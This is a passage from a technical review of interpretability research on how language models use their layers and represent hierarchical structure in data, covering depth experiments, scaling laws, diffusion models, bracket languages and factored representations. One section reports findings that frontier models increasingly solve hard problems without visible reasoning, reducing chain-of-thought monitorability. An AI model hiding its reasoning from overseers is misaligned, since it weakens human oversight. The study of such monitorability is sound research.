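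Refining a prediction can still take substantial computation. In the synthetic-grammar models trained on varied trees, the second half of the network also worked on the prediction, and it appeared to carry out the downward half of the parsing calculation there. But according to the skipping experiments, if Llama builds phrases or intermediate results for later tokens to use, it does so mostly in the first half of its layers. There is some direct evidence of building there, in pairs of layers where the later one relies on what the earlier one wrote. Such pairs occur in known mechanisms like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

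### Do harder problems use more layers?

The parentheses in ((2 + 3) × 4) − 1 set the order of the calculation. A network that worked it out step by step would add 2 and 3 in an early layer, multiply by 4 in a later one, and subtract 1 later still. Once it had the sum, it would no longer need the vectors for 2 and 3, but it would need the vector for 1 until the subtraction.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern using a method they call residual erasure. At a chosen layer, they replaced one token's vector with an average vector that carries no information about the problem, and measured how much the answer changed. Repeating this at every layer shows how far into the network the answer still depends on that token. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and hardly at all after that. The numbers used in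 later steps did not stay important for more layers than the others. The results were less clear for a question that required two facts in succession, but the second half of the network again made little difference.

To compare many problems, the researchers computed a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If four layers have effects of 3, 3, 1 and 1, the score is (3 + 6 + 3 + 4) / 8 = 2. If the effects are 1, 1, 3 and 3, the score is 3. The score did not increase with the number of facts a question linked, or with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems. The researchers used 20 examples for each level of difficulty.

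The linked questions are a better test than the mathematics problems because the number of facts to combine is known. The difficulty of a mathematics problem is only a proxy for the computation needed at each token. A problem may be hard because its solution takes many easy written steps. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the models solve harder problems without using more layers.

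Their last main experiment compared a shallow model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers), with a deep one, Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). For every pair of layers across the two models, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, layer 14 of the small model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The researchers therefore describe the large model as a stretched-out version of the small one. If it had used its additional layers for new computations, its last layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model.

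This evidence comes from a single pair of models. The measure also compares the size of the error with the size of the whole vector, so a new computation whose result takes up only a small part of that vector would barely affect the score, even if it were essential for hard problems.

Transformers can learn to use later layers for later steps of a calculation. Small models did so when Csordás and colleagues trained them from scratch on arithmetic alone. The effect was stronger in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, particularly when the model was trained to predict only the answers. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same problems made little difference. The large models' fixed use of depth therefore seems to come at least partly from how they were pretrained, not from an inability of transformers to use depth differently.

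Qwen 3 32B was also an exception among the large models. Its early layers made little use of one another's results from earlier tokens. It began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40, in the second half of the network, where it drew on everything the earlier layers had stored.

### Reasoning models and proteins

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These included versions trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write out long chains of reasoning. The tasks ranged from completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) to school mathematics (GSM8K) and a demanding mathematics contest (AIME).

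They used several definitions of the point where refinement begins. The table uses two of them for the largest model, which has 64 layers numbered from 0. The first number in each cell is the layer where additions to the stream switch from erasing to strengthening. The second is the layer where the difference between the early prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum.

| Version of Qwen 2.5 32B | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
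|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43 / 60 | 46 / 57 | 46 / 59 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 43 / 60 | 46 / 58 | 43 / 58 |
| Trained on long reasoning | 42 / 58 | 42 / 55 | 46 / 57 |

Neither harder tasks nor training on long reasoning moved these points consistently deeper. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they write more steps, not because they compute more deeply at each token. But one definition puts the start of refinement roughly two-thirds of the way through the network, and the other puts it at nine-tenths. The results can also be erratic. For the smallest reasoning model, the second definition gives layer 1 on school mathematics but layers 20 and 24 on the other tasks. Hu and colleagues call their measures somewhat unstable. The table is better evidence that nothing changed dramatically than that any particular layer marks a boundary.

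The pattern also appears in protein models, including those not trained to predict the next token. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families, which learn from sequences of amino acids. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in masked ones or gradually restore a corrupted sequence. In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on the layers after them, and this was often clearer in larger models. In the largest models of the ESM2 family, the middle layers predicted the effects of mutations nearly as well as the last layer.

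The exceptions suggest that a model's training data and design affect which layers do the main computation. ESM3 learns from protein sequences and three-dimensional structures. In about the first 60% of its layers, it represented a protein similarly whether it received the sequence or the structure, and its predictions of mutation effects hardly improved until the later layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form before the main computation starts. In ProGen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, the contrast between early and late layers did not grow with model size.

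### Reasoning that models do not write down

One could read these studies as implying that a language model can do only a fixed and fairly shallow amount of reasoning before it has to write something. Writing helps because each new token gives the model another pass through all its layers, with its earlier conclusions available as input. On this reading, hard problems should require visible reasoning.

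Evidence from late 2026 goes against that prediction. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. That fits the finding that fine-tuning barely changed how Llama uses its layers, while training from scratch did change it.

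Csordás et al. and Hu et al. studied which layers models use. They tested open models, almost all with 70 billion parameters or fewer, which are well behind the frontier of late 2026. The newer findings come from different models and are about which problems those models can solve, not which layers they use. A model might solve harder problems within the same layers, by working on several parts at once or by using more specialised shortcuts it has learned. Newer models might instead spread successive steps over successive layers, as the small arithmetic models did. Residual erasure could help distinguish these possibilities if researchers applied it to a frontier model as it solved multi-step problems without writing out any steps.

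## Predictions from synthetic hierarchies tested on natural data

Nobody knows the hidden tree behind a news article, so some researchers test for hierarchy indirectly. They predict a measurable effect of hierarchy, confirm it on synthetic data whose tree they know, and then look for it in natural data or in models trained on that data.

A match between a prediction and natural data is evidence of hierarchy in the data only if a process without nested hidden symbols would be unlikely to produce the same effect. One such flat process chooses one topic for a document and then draws every word independently from that topic's vocabulary.

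### Scaling laws from the statistics of text

A language model's loss tends to fall towards a minimum as a power of the number of training tokens, P. Researchers call this a scaling law and usually find the exponent by fitting a curve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the exponent from two properties of the text. The first is that correlations between tokens weaken with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The second is that a predictor's uncertainty about the next token falls towards a minimum as it uses more of the previous tokens, with the excess over that minimum shrinking as n^(−γ) for n tokens of context.

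The derivation extends the counting argument for the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM). Sampling noise in a dataset is proportional to 1/√P, so a model can detect correlations only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining error comes from the context beyond it:

```
loss − minimum  ∝  P^( −γ / 2β )
```

The table gives the measured values for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The last column is calculated from β.

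| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent | Extra data needed to double the usable context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 3.4 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 3.7 times as much |

Transformers trained from scratch on these texts improved at about the predicted rates. Their learning curves for different context lengths coincided after the researchers rescaled them using β and γ.

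Counting long contexts directly is infeasible, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models. The prediction therefore depends on those models as well as the text. However, different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is mostly a property of the text. The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, so the theory remains untested on long documents.

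A flat process, one without a hierarchy, could also pass this test, because the derivation assumes only the two power laws and fast learning within the usable context. Power-law correlations rule out the simplest flat processes, such as Markov chains, whose short, fixed memory makes correlations decay exponentially. But in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found scaling laws even in models trained on random walks on graphs, where the data have no explicit power-law structure. The match is better evidence about how models learn. As in the RHM, more data seems to help mainly by letting models use more distant context.

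### Words and image patches that change together

A diffusion model generates data by learning to reverse a process that gradually adds noise. In a forward-backward experiment, researchers add some noise to an existing example, let the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. For text, they add noise by masking tokens.

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart showed that in some RHMs an example's class (the symbol at the root) changes abruptly at a critical noise level. Some low-level features of the original survive even when the class has changed.

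Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, derived a further effect. Replacing a hidden symbol changes many of the tokens below it, so tokens should change in blocks, and the blocks should be largest near the critical noise level, where symbols high in the tree become uncertain. They measured block size with a quantity called susceptibility:

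```
χ  =  Σ C(i, j) / Σ C(i, i)
```

C(i, j) is the covariance between changes at positions i and j. The numerator sums C over all pairs of positions, and the denominator sums it only over each position paired with itself. If all tokens change independently, χ is 1. If they always change in groups of four, and the groups are independent of each other, χ is 4.

In an RHM with 512 tokens per string, χ peaked when about 30% of the tokens were masked, the same point at which the class changed. The researchers also ran a diffusion language model on WikiText passages of 128 tokens. Isolated words changed when few tokens were masked, and clusters of words changed together as more were masked. The typical range of these correlations peaked at seven or eight tokens, when about 60% were masked. In image models, the peak came at 60% to 70% of the full noising process. The researchers compared image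 patches using a separate vision network that mixes information between patches, and this mixing may have added to the correlations.

They also tested one flat alternative, a random field with long-range correlations but no hidden symbols. In that field, the correlation range kept growing until the noise was complete, with no earlier peak. Long-range correlations alone therefore don't produce such a peak.

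A single level of hidden symbols might be enough to produce the WikiText result. Suppose text consists of independent eight-word phrases from a very large stock, with the same words recurring in many phrases. When most words in a phrase are visible, they identify it, and only interchangeable words change. When one or two are visible, the model may restore the whole phrase or replace it, so its words change together. When none are visible, the model almost never restores the original phrase, and any word that stays the same does so by coincidence. The correlations would therefore peak before complete masking, at about the range found in WikiText. The WikiText result is good evidence for hidden units roughly as long as a phrase, but it doesn't show that those units belong to larger ones.

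### Activations that stay similar along the text

Cagnetta and Acevedo looked for an effect inside the network. Symbols higher in the tree govern longer stretches of text. If a layer keeps a record of such a symbol from one token to the next, its activations at distant positions should resemble each other. Their measure of this resemblance is the autocorrelation:

```
c(τ)  =  average of φ(T − τ) · φ(T)
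```

Here φ(T) is a layer's activation vector at a reference position T, and φ(T − τ) is its vector τ tokens earlier. The researchers first shift and rescale the vectors so that their average is zero and their average squared length is 1. If one hidden variable accounts for 30% of the variation at both positions, along the same directions, and everything else is unrelated, the autocorrelation is 0.3. If the layer represents the variable along perpendicular directions at the two positions, the variable adds nothing to the autocorrelation, which can therefore miss information that persists.

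They first used the 32-token RHM strings described earlier and fitted each activation vector as a sum of contributions from all 63 nodes of the tree at once. In this fit, unlike in a probe, a parent symbol's contribution excludes anything its children individually explain.

The results quantify the earlier finding that layers match levels less closely towards the top of the tree, even though this network predicts almost optimally. In the first layer, the level-2 symbol accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation at tokens that complete a pair. In the second, the level-3 symbol accounted for 70% to 99% at tokens that complete a group of four. The third layer represented level-4 symbols where their spans ended, but it also began to represent level-5 symbols before their spans were complete. At token 16, where the first level-5 span ends, the third layer mostly represented two level-3 symbols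 instead. In the fourth layer, the completed level-5 symbol accounted for only 7.5% of the variation.

The known tree also explains the shape of the autocorrelation. At token 31, an optimal predictor needs the symbols above tokens 29–30, 25–28 and 17–24. The network can complete its representations of these symbols at tokens 30, 28 and 24, then carry them forward. The autocorrelation between token 31 and earlier tokens should therefore drop after lags of 1, 3 and 7. In the fourth layer, it fell by a factor of about 7 after lag 3 and 13 after lag 7. The three symbols and the tree's other nodes together accounted for most of the measured autocorrelation at these lags, and the drops appeared one by one during training as the loss fell. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

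For natural text, Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in place of the unknown hidden symbols. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few active directions, called features. The persistence of a feature is the number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active. In five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters, persistence and autocorrelation both grew with depth, although persistence levelled off or dipped slightly in the last quarter of the layers. The correlation between persistence and autocorrelation across each model's layers ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model, the text and the kind of average.

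Most features stay active only briefly, even in deep layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the average persistence of the 1,000 most active features rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper layers, though a few features lasted for tens of tokens.

The researchers then removed features from the activations in the deepest layer with an available sparse autoencoder. They used long stretches in which a very persistent feature stayed active, and normally took the last token of the stretch as the reference. The table gives the range of results across the five models and two text collections.

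| What they removed | Change in autocorrelation (%) |
|---|---|
| One persistent feature | −3.0 to −13.3 |
| That feature and two other persistent ones | −4.4 to −24.3 |
| All active features | −43.7 to −68.3 |
| One active feature that did not persist | 0 to −0.7 |
| One persistent feature, with the reference one to three tokens after it stopped | +0.2 to −9.4 |

The researchers deleted directions from stored vectors and recalculated the dot products without running the rest of the model, so this is more a calculation on the vectors than a causal test. Deleting a direction that two vectors share normally makes them less similar. The non-persistent feature was a weak control because it also made up less of the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, it typically accounted for 0.29% of a vector's squared length, against 1.2% for the persistent feature. The more informative finding is that one feature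 can account for as much as 13% of the similarity between two vectors.

The autocorrelation's growth with depth is also weak evidence for a tree. In the untrained RHM network, the autocorrelation rose from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth, because attention at both positions averaged over many of the same tokens. In natural text, a topic shared by a whole passage could have a similar effect. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested for this by shuffling the token positions within each sequence. The autocorrelation then no longer depended on distance but still grew with depth. When they instead subtracted each sequence's average vector from the unshuffled activations, the remaining autocorrelation grew only through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off.

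Most of the growth in feature persistence disappeared after shuffling, so it depends on word order. But a process without hierarchy could still produce it. Tense, speaker and place might each change at their own rate, without any containing the others. In a tree, spans never partly overlap, so a section can end only where a paragraph ends. Researchers could test for a tree structure by checking whether long-lasting features tend to switch off at the same points as shorter-lived ones.

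### Two languages with the same upper rules

A sentence and its translation differ in words and grammar but share most of their meaning. Doshi and colleagues modelled this with two synthetic languages that have the same upper rules but different lower rules and symbols. To make a translation pair, they generated the upper part of a tree and completed it separately in each language. They then compared trained transformers' representations of the two strings.

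Their main measure, information imbalance, tests whether sentences that are close together in one language are also close together in the other. For each of N sentences, it finds the nearest neighbour in language A and then ranks that neighbour by distance among the translations in language B:

```
imbalance  =  (2 / N) × average rank
```

With 2,048 sentences, an average rank of 1,024 gives an imbalance of 1, which means the two arrangements are unrelated. An average rank of 102 gives about 0.1. The researchers averaged the results from both directions.

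The hypothetical belief-propagation network holds its most abstract beliefs, which concern the symbols that the two languages share, in its middle layers. Imbalance should therefore be lowest, and similarity greatest, in those layers. Transformers trained on the synthetic languages followed this pattern, and similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. The pattern appeared even between two networks that had each been trained on only one of the languages. OLMo-3-7B had a similar profile for English and Polish. But researchers already knew about the middle-layer peak in multilingual models, so here the theory explains an earlier observation.

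The theory also led to a new prediction. In the first half of the network, each layer adds more abstract information while the residual stream retains language-specific details for later use. Removing whatever the previous layer already contained should therefore make translations more similar. Doshi and colleagues call the remainder layerwise novelty:

```
novelty of layer k  =  h_k − ( h_(k−1) W + b )
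```

Here h_k is the representation at layer k, and the bracketed term is its best linear prediction from the previous layer. On the synthetic languages, novelty increased similarity in the first half of the network and reduced it in the second half, where novelty removed shared information that earlier layers had computed.

In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, novelty made the vectors of translations more similar across most layers for English–Romanian and English–Polish. Further tests with EuroLLM-9B, German and Finnish generally gave the same result in the middle layers. Subtracting the previous layer's vector instead raised similarity less consistently. The results support the prediction for the early and middle layers, but the theory also predicts that novelty should lower similarity in the second half of the layers, so the increase extended somewhat further than predicted.

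A flat process with shared content could explain much of this. Suppose each document has a mixture of topics, and each language has its own words for every topic. A network might turn words into topics and then topics back into words, so translations would be most similar in its middle layers. If the residual stream also retained the original words, subtracting the predictable part would again expose the shared content. These findings therefore support a division between shared content and language-specific form, but not a tree with several levels. The effect of the number of shared levels is stronger evidence for hierarchy, but closely related natural languages also share vocabulary and word order, which could make their representations similar too.

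A model can also represent two languages with similar geometry but different coordinates. Suppose two sentences have the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) in language A, and their translations have (0, 1) and (0, 3) in language B. The distance between the two sentences is 2 in both languages, but a probe that reads only the first number can tell them apart only in A.

To test whether the network used shared coordinates for the two languages, Doshi and colleagues trained probes for shared hidden symbols on one language and applied them to the other. The probes transferred poorly when no training strings mixed the languages, regardless of how much data the network had seen. Transfer improved when they replaced some subtrees with their counterparts from the other language. The amount of training data needed for transfer was inversely proportional to the replacement rate.

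This helps to interpret the structural probes that Chi, Hewitt and Manning transferred between languages in multilingual BERT. The probes can transfer only if the languages at least partly share coordinates, which a common hierarchy would not guarantee. The shared coordinates could come from mixed-language text as well as from the shared pieces of words mentioned earlier.

### Mechanisms that appear only with hierarchical data

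Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, proposed that hierarchy in training data gives rise to three mechanisms that researchers often find in language models:

- Induction heads are the copying mechanism described earlier. An induction head's score is the amount of attention it pays to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.
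- A function vector is a compact summary of a task that a model forms from examples in its context. Rohweder and colleagues extracted attention outputs from the earlier parts of a sequence, added them to a run on the last part alone, and measured how much the score of the correct token rose.
- Compensation after ablation, also called the Hydra effect, occurs when researchers disable one component and later components contribute more to the correct prediction.

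Their explanation is that different parts of a context provide separate evidence about the same hidden variable. If each of two passages makes one value three times as likely as another, together they make it nine times as likely. A network may develop separate components to collect this evidence, and when one of them fails, another can partly take over.

They also offer a proof that compensation should follow. The proof assumes that the disabled component's contribution averages roughly zero once the true hidden variable and the rest of the network's output are fixed. This seems doubtful, because a component that estimates the variable well would usually push in the direction of the variable's true value.

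To test the idea, they generated sequences of 16 segments with eight tokens each. A global variable influenced a local variable in every segment. Six tokens in each segment gave evidence about the local variable, the seventh was a fixed cue, and the eighth depended on both variables. The flat version had the same segments and vocabulary but no global variable, so earlier segments could not help predict the last token of a later one.

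Across ten matched pairs of small transformers, all three mechanisms were much stronger in the models trained on hierarchical data. The differences between paired models averaged 1.8 to 4.5 times their standard deviation. These differences include the one for compensation after disabling single attention heads, but the difference after disabling whole layers was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

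Removing the global variable removes both the upper level of the hierarchy and every useful connection between segments. A flat process in which one topic directly influences every token would keep those connections, and its tokens would also provide separate evidence about a shared variable. The explanation based on separate evidence would therefore apply to that process too, so the experiment shows that connections across the context matter, but not that they have to be nested.

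A larger experiment compared two models of 17 million parameters with OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text. One small model learned from flat data, in which each token depended only on a short run of previous tokens. The other learned from data generated by a grammar that divides documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences. Induction heads appeared in the grammar-trained model after about 6,000 training steps and developed much as they did in OLMo-1B. The grammar-trained model also compensated for disabled layers more strongly than OLMo-1B did. The model trained on flat data developed neither induction heads nor the ability to compensate for disabled layers.

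To save computing time, the researchers did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, so this experiment compares only two of the mechanisms with natural text. The grammar-trained model represented the grammar's hierarchy, at least geometrically. In layers 5 to 10 of the model's 16, a structural probe recovered about 90% of the links in the grammar's trees.

Rohweder and colleagues regard hierarchy as the only relevant difference between the two synthetic datasets. But their grammar also gives each document its own common and rare words, so a word that appears once in a document is more likely to appear there again. This rewards a model for looking back at earlier occurrences, which is what induction heads do. The paper cites earlier work that links learning from context to bursts of repeated words. The experiments lack a control dataset that is flat but gives each document its own word frequencies.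 If models trained on it also developed induction heads and compensation, repetition within documents would be enough to explain both.

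## Networks that perform well without mirroring the hierarchy

Strings of balanced brackets have an obvious hierarchy and a well-known method for processing it, so researchers can tell when a network solves the task some other way. These strings form a Dyck language, in which every bracket closes in the right order, as in `[ ( ) ]` but not `[ ( ] )`. The standard method uses a list called a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing the latest one when its matching closing bracket appears. After `( [ ]`, the stack contains only `(`, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be `)`.

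A transformer could do something similar with attention. At each position, a head would attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, producing a clear pattern in the attention weights. Earlier studies had found such patterns in some trained networks, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer can process brackets perfectly without such patterns.

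### Why many attention patterns work

The proof concerns two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output for a bracket depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. For such a network to predict optimally on strings of any length, matching brackets must cancel each other out. Wen and colleagues express this as a balance condition:

```
( e(open) − e(close) )ᵀ  W_Kᵀ W_Q  ( e(q) − e(q′) )  =  0
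```

Here e is the first layer's vector for a bracket, open and close are any matching pair, and q and q′ are any two closing brackets from which the network attends. The matrices W_Q and W_K turn these vectors into attention scores. The difference between an opening bracket's score and its partner's must be the same whichever closing bracket the network attends from.

Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Suppose `(` and its partner score 2 and 1 from one position, and 5 and 4 from another. The scores differ by 1 in both cases, so `(` gets about 2.7 times as much weight as its partner from both positions. If `(` contributes a vector v and its partner contributes −2.7v, the weighted contributions cancel in both cases. If the second pair of scores were 5 and 5, no fixed non-zero vectors could cancel in both.

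Cancellation is necessary because inserting matched pairs into a string doesn't change which bracket has to close next. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders would add up as more pairs were inserted. The network rescales the total to a standard length, so they would eventually outweigh the contribution of the bracket that has to close next. Wen and colleagues also proved that the condition is sufficient, given suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough feedforward network after the attention step.

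Uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight, meets the condition because all the score differences are zero. After `( [ ]`, the two square brackets cancel, so the sum contains only `(` and a marker for the start of the string. Networks trained with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy.

The first layer of such a network computes each bracket's depth, and the sum that attention produces contains the unmatched brackets, just as a stack would. The network therefore represents the hierarchy, even though nesting can't be seen in its attention pattern. The theorem shows why it is risky to infer an algorithm from attention patterns.

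### What trained bracket networks do

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. Every model predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The patterns also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. On one test string, the average squared difference between two runs' attention patterns, summed over all pairs of positions, was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer to provide only bracket type and nesting depth reduced the difference to 0.24 in one set-up. Much of the variation therefore probably came from what the first layer learned.

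These models had not learned an exact algorithm, and their accuracy was much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. The researchers then penalised the network whenever adding balanced brackets to the start of a string changed its later predictions. This brought the attention closer to the balance condition and improved accuracy on long strings.

Some networks do depend on attention to the matching bracket. Sharma and colleagues established this by blocking that attention rather than by inspecting the attention pattern.

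A single weight matrix can also be misleading, because it doesn't determine what the whole network does. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting suitable weights from a large enough random transformer will almost certainly yield a close approximation of any given smaller one. Two transformers that compute different functions can therefore have an identical matrix at any chosen place. Trained matrices may usually be more informative, since the networks in this proof are artificial.

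### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared the complete internals of networks with the same behaviour. Each network draws one picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputting a colour. The picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so two networks that draw the same picture behave identically.

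One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures drawn by neural networks, choosing which ones would have offspring. An evolutionary algorithm altered the chosen networks' weights and sometimes added units. After many generations, one lineage produced a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into ordinary layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

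They first displayed each neuron's activation at every pixel as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures were symmetrical from early layers onwards, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the pictures did not become symmetrical until the output, and many neurons had fine patterns unrelated to a skull. The evolved network contained only 24 distinct patterns, while the other had far more.

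The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink, while in the other network it only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled, because features that should vary separately affect each other. Individual neurons might be the wrong units to examine, so they also looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and moved the weights in random directions, and they found the same contrast.

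Results from networks that each draw one picture are hard to generalise. Training on a single skull doesn't penalise a network for learning the two sides separately, since it never has to draw another skull. The comparison may also favour the evolved network, because visitors chose its ancestors partly for the interesting variations they produced. The assessment is largely visual. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on many skulls would lead a network to represent their symmetry only once.

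Their evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it did not use one general method for addition. GPT-4 succeeded with both, but as the skull experiment shows, we can't tell from correct answers whether a single method has replaced the separate ones.

### Can training produce more regular internals?

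Gradient descent does not inevitably produce fracture. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a butterfly and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, penalising the first when its activations were hard to reconstruct. The butterflies were nearly identical with and without this penalty, but the penalty made the activations more regular and symmetrical.

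Because the penalty directly encourages regularity, its effect on learning is more informative. Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where answers wrap around after 96. One run without the penalty fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new problems, a form of delayed generalisation called grokking. The penalty made a typical run generalise about 12 times sooner.

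Differences between the internals of two networks can also become visible when training continues. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this with the function |x|, which ignores a number's sign. They built one network by hand to compute

```
|x|  =  max(0, x) + max(0, −x)
```

and trained another to give the same outputs. In the hand-built network, one later weight can change the slope on both sides at once. They then retrained both networks using only positive numbers, repeatedly lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again. After 20 cycles, the hand-built network had kept its accuracy on negative numbers much better. Evolved picture networks had a similar advantage. When the researchers retrained them only on the area around the skull's mouth, the rest of the skull stayed intact.

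The advantage depends on whether the new task suits the network's structure. Retraining the hand-built network towards a sawtooth shape increased the damage, and painting an X on one side of the skull damaged every kind of network. With |x|, changing the slope in one jump instead of several small steps also caused more forgetting. So did adding spare neurons to the evolved networks. The original retraining targets for the pictures came from varying the evolved networks' own weights, which could have favored those networks unfairly. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to make new versions of the skull. The evolved network still forgot less on the two they report in detail, though not every generated target worked equally well.

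### Evidence that transformers separate hidden parts

Training can also produce orderly internal structure without a special penalty. *Transformers learn factored representations* uses data from five hidden processes that run in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols has its own token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus a start marker. Nothing in the token numbers indicates that each combination is made of five symbols.

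The theory predicts two possible geometries. A network could keep a joint representation of all combinations of hidden states, which would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. It could also keep a factored representation. The belief state for each process varies in two dimensions, so each of the five processes would have its own plane, at right angles to the others, and the network would need only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

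After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in a transformer's activations, whereas the joint representation would have needed 135. The planes for different processes were also nearly perpendicular. A larger transformer with 480 dimensions in its residual stream gave similar results, so a lack of space doesn't explain the factoring. The transformers also factored their representations when each process depended on those before it in a chain, provided that the beliefs about each process could still be updated separately after each new token.

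Factoring loses information if the processes remain linked after the network receives the token. To create such links, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. Only genuine tokens give evidence about the processes, and each gives evidence about all five. If later tokens suggest that an earlier one was genuine, the beliefs about all five processes change together, a connection that separate planes cannot represent.

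Transformers still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number when 20% of the tokens were random, but with more noise they gradually spread into more dimensions as training continued, which improved their predictions. Recurrent networks also tended towards factoring, but larger ones matched the predicted dimensions less exactly. A transformer's internal representations can therefore be simpler than the data early in training, so finding separate parts inside a network doesn't prove that the data have equally separate parts.

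These results don't contradict the skull experiment. The five processes appear in many combinations, so a network benefits from representing each one separately, a benefit that a single skull doesn't offer. The two studies also measured different things. The transformer experiments measured where activations lie, but not whether one mechanism or several unconnected ones put them there. The activations could therefore be factored while the weights that compute them are fractured. The networks may also be tracking next-symbol predictions instead of hidden states, the same doubt that Balcells and colleagues raised about Mess3. Finally, even the linked processes are not nested inside one another as phrases are, so the experiments leave open whether transformers prefer representations that match a tree.

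### Training data that fit two rules

Researchers can find out whether networks prefer tree-based rules by training them on sentences that fit two rules, then testing them on sentences where the rules disagree. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) did this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* by training networks to turn statements into questions. The tree-based rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and the word-order rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules turn "My cat does chase the dogs that do bark" into "Does my cat chase the dogs that do bark?"

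The two rules turn "My cat that doesn't bite does purr" into different questions. The tree-based rule correctly gives "Does my cat that doesn't bite purr?", while the word-order rule gives "Doesn't my cat that bite does purr?" A second task was to change verbs from past to present tense. In "My cat by the dogs slept", the tree-based rule makes the verb agree with "cat", while the word-order rule makes it agree with "dogs", the nearest noun.

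McCoy and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network, including GRUs, which read a sentence word by word, and networks whose connections follow a tree the researchers supply. The table shows how often some of them chose the tree-based answer when the rules disagreed, as a median percentage over 100 runs.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 1 | 4 |
| GRU with attention based on location | 78 | 0 |
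| GRU with brackets in the text to mark phrases | 35 | 0 |
| Tree-shaped network with incorrect trees | 5 | 7 |
| Tree-shaped network with correct trees | 99 | 94 |

The GRU with attention has no general preference for tree-based rules, since it favored them on the question task but not on the tense task. Another type of network chose the tree-based answer anywhere from 17% to 90% of the time, depending only on its random seed. GRUs could learn either a tree-based or a word-order rule when the training data clearly supported it, so their preference for word order doesn't come from an inability to learn the tree-based rule.

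*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported a preference for word order in transformers too. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute that result largely to stopping training too early. When accuracy on familiar types of sentence levelled off, average accuracy on sentences where the rules give different answers was still below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With much longer training it rose to roughly 80%, a late change that Murty and colleagues call structural grokking. Among models with 2 to 10 layers, this happened most reliably at intermediate depths and rarely or never in the shallowest and deepest models.

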